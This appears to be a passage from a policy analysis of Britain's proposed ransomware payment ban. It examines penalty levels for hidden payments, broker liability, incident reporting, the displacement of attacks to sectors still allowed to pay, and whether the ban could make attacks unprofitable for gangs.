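Several things limit the danger that a gang will threaten to expose an illegal payment. The threat isn't entirely new, because paying a criminal under sanctions is already illegal, and Britain has sanctioned 63 Russian-speaking ransomware criminals since 2024, according to the Cabinet Office. Exposing a payment also gives the police a transaction to trace and shows future victims that paying doesn't end the demands. These risks should restrain a gang that wants to protect its reputation, but not one that plans to change its name soon.

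### Making it cheap to admit a payment

Kaplow and Shavell's condition for honest reporting applies to payments as well as breaches. For the firm that reported the breach but hid the payment, meeting that condition would mean cutting the €1.0m penalty to €0.3m if it had disclosed the payment.

Even a discount that large wouldn't encourage the firm in this case to pay and then confess. It would owe €0.3m plus the ransom, and would get only the gang's promise not to publish, which could lower its fine by at most €0.3m.

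A firm that hid both the breach and the payment is harder to deal with. Coming forward has to cost it less than the €1.05m it expects to lose by staying silent, but more than the €1.0m an honest firm pays, or honest firms would be worse off. That leaves a range of only €50,000. If legislators raised the penalty for a hidden payment to €2.0m, silence would cost an expected €1.35m, and they could set the cost of a late confession anywhere between €1.0m and €1.35m. A harsh penalty for hidden payments and a mild one for admitted payments therefore work better than a moderate penalty for both.

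Lawmakers could also punish the broker that processes an unlawful payment and reduce the victim's penalty. The gang would then have less to threaten the victim with. Brokers are fewer and easier to inspect than victims, and the Home Office says it is discussing liability with the financial sector.

If the law only requires victims to report a payment afterwards, the payment gives a gang much less extra leverage, because the victim can end the secrecy by reporting it. But a victim who thinks the report will lead to a fine for the breach has a reason to hide the payment, and the gang can then threaten to reveal it. The Cabinet Office says that government, law enforcement and intelligence agencies need the information in the new incident reports, but doesn't mention the privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Parliament will have to decide whether the ICO sees these reports.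 If it does, some victims will hide their payments. Otherwise, a gang can still demand money for not telling the ICO about the breach.

### Payments underground

One organisation told the Home Office that penalties "could push incidents underground", where neither police nor researchers would see them. Other respondents pointed out that a British company might pay through a parent company or another entity abroad.

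The Home Office replies that most reputable cryptocurrency brokers would refuse to handle an unlawful payment and that victims would struggle to find another route. This is a reasonable answer for a school or water company that has never bought bitcoin, but a weaker one for a multinational. The payment in Liska's example could be made through a vaguely described invoice, without a disreputable broker.

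Many ransom payments are already hidden. Only about a fifth of Hive's victims reported to law enforcement, although most of them had broken no law by paying. A ban can't make those payments much more hidden, but it could lead victims who now report and pay openly to stop reporting. Nobody knows how many such victims there are.

How much of this matters will depend on enforcement. Martin reports that British authorities opened their first investigation into a suspected breach of cyber sanctions only this year. If the payment ban is enforced as rarely, the chance of discovery will be far below the 30% in the worked example. At 10%, paying and hiding the breach would cost an expected €0.35m even with the €1.0m penalty, and the gang's leverage before payment would be €0.65m.

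### Attacks on those still allowed to pay

A payment ban that covers only some organisations might also move attacks to the others. The Home Office rates this risk as low because ransomware criminals attack whatever victims they can reach. But the ban is supposed to deter attacks on the organisations it covers, and it won't if criminals don't choose victims by sector.

A payment ban could still reduce the harm to councils even if gangs break in at random, because a gang may choose which intrusions deserve more work. Once it finds that a council can't pay, it may move on before it spends days copying files and writing threats. The time saved would go into other victims. The Home Office accepts that possibility but answers that an attack on an ordinary company does less national damage than one on a power station. That is true of locked systems but much less true of stolen data, because a stolen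 medical record does its owner the same harm whether it came from a hospital or a private clinic.

The ban would have little effect on gangs' income. Zorz reports that participants in a 2025 RUSI workshop thought British victims probably make up a single-digit percentage of the world's total. If one in 15 of a gang's victims is British, the ban covers a quarter of those, and they would otherwise have paid as often as other victims, the gang would lose less than 2% of its payments.

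Galinkin calculates that an average attack stops being profitable only when the payment rate falls to between 2.5% and 4.6%, depending on the size of the ransom. Bans would have to stop more than three-quarters of all payments to bring a 20% payment rate down to 4.6%. Galinkin's cost figures date from 2021, and gangs might quit for other work before profits reached zero, but a ban on a few sectors in one country could not bring the payment rate down to even a much higher threshold.

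Some people favour banning all victims from paying, so that attacks could not shift to British victims who were still allowed to pay. A quarter of respondents to the British consultation wanted such a ban, but the Home Office found little support for it in industry, where the consensus is that victims should be able to pay as a last resort.

That argument is about locked systems. The 43% of respondents who wanted exceptions to the ban were mostly thinking of threats to life or the loss of critical services. Paying attackers not to publish stolen data doesn't restore any service, and the Home Office reports an industry consensus that the government should reduce such payments. A general ban on these payments would therefore do less damage than a general ban on ransoms.

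If lawmakers banned only payments to suppress stolen data, gangs would respond by encrypting a few files and claiming the whole ransom was for the decryption key. Lawmakers could limit this by allowing payment only where victims can show that they need the key to recover. New York already requires a similar explanation. Some exceptions would still be hard to refuse. If a gang stole the addresses of people hiding from violent partners, the charity that held them might think it worth paying for even an unreliable promise not to publish them, though it should also warn those people.
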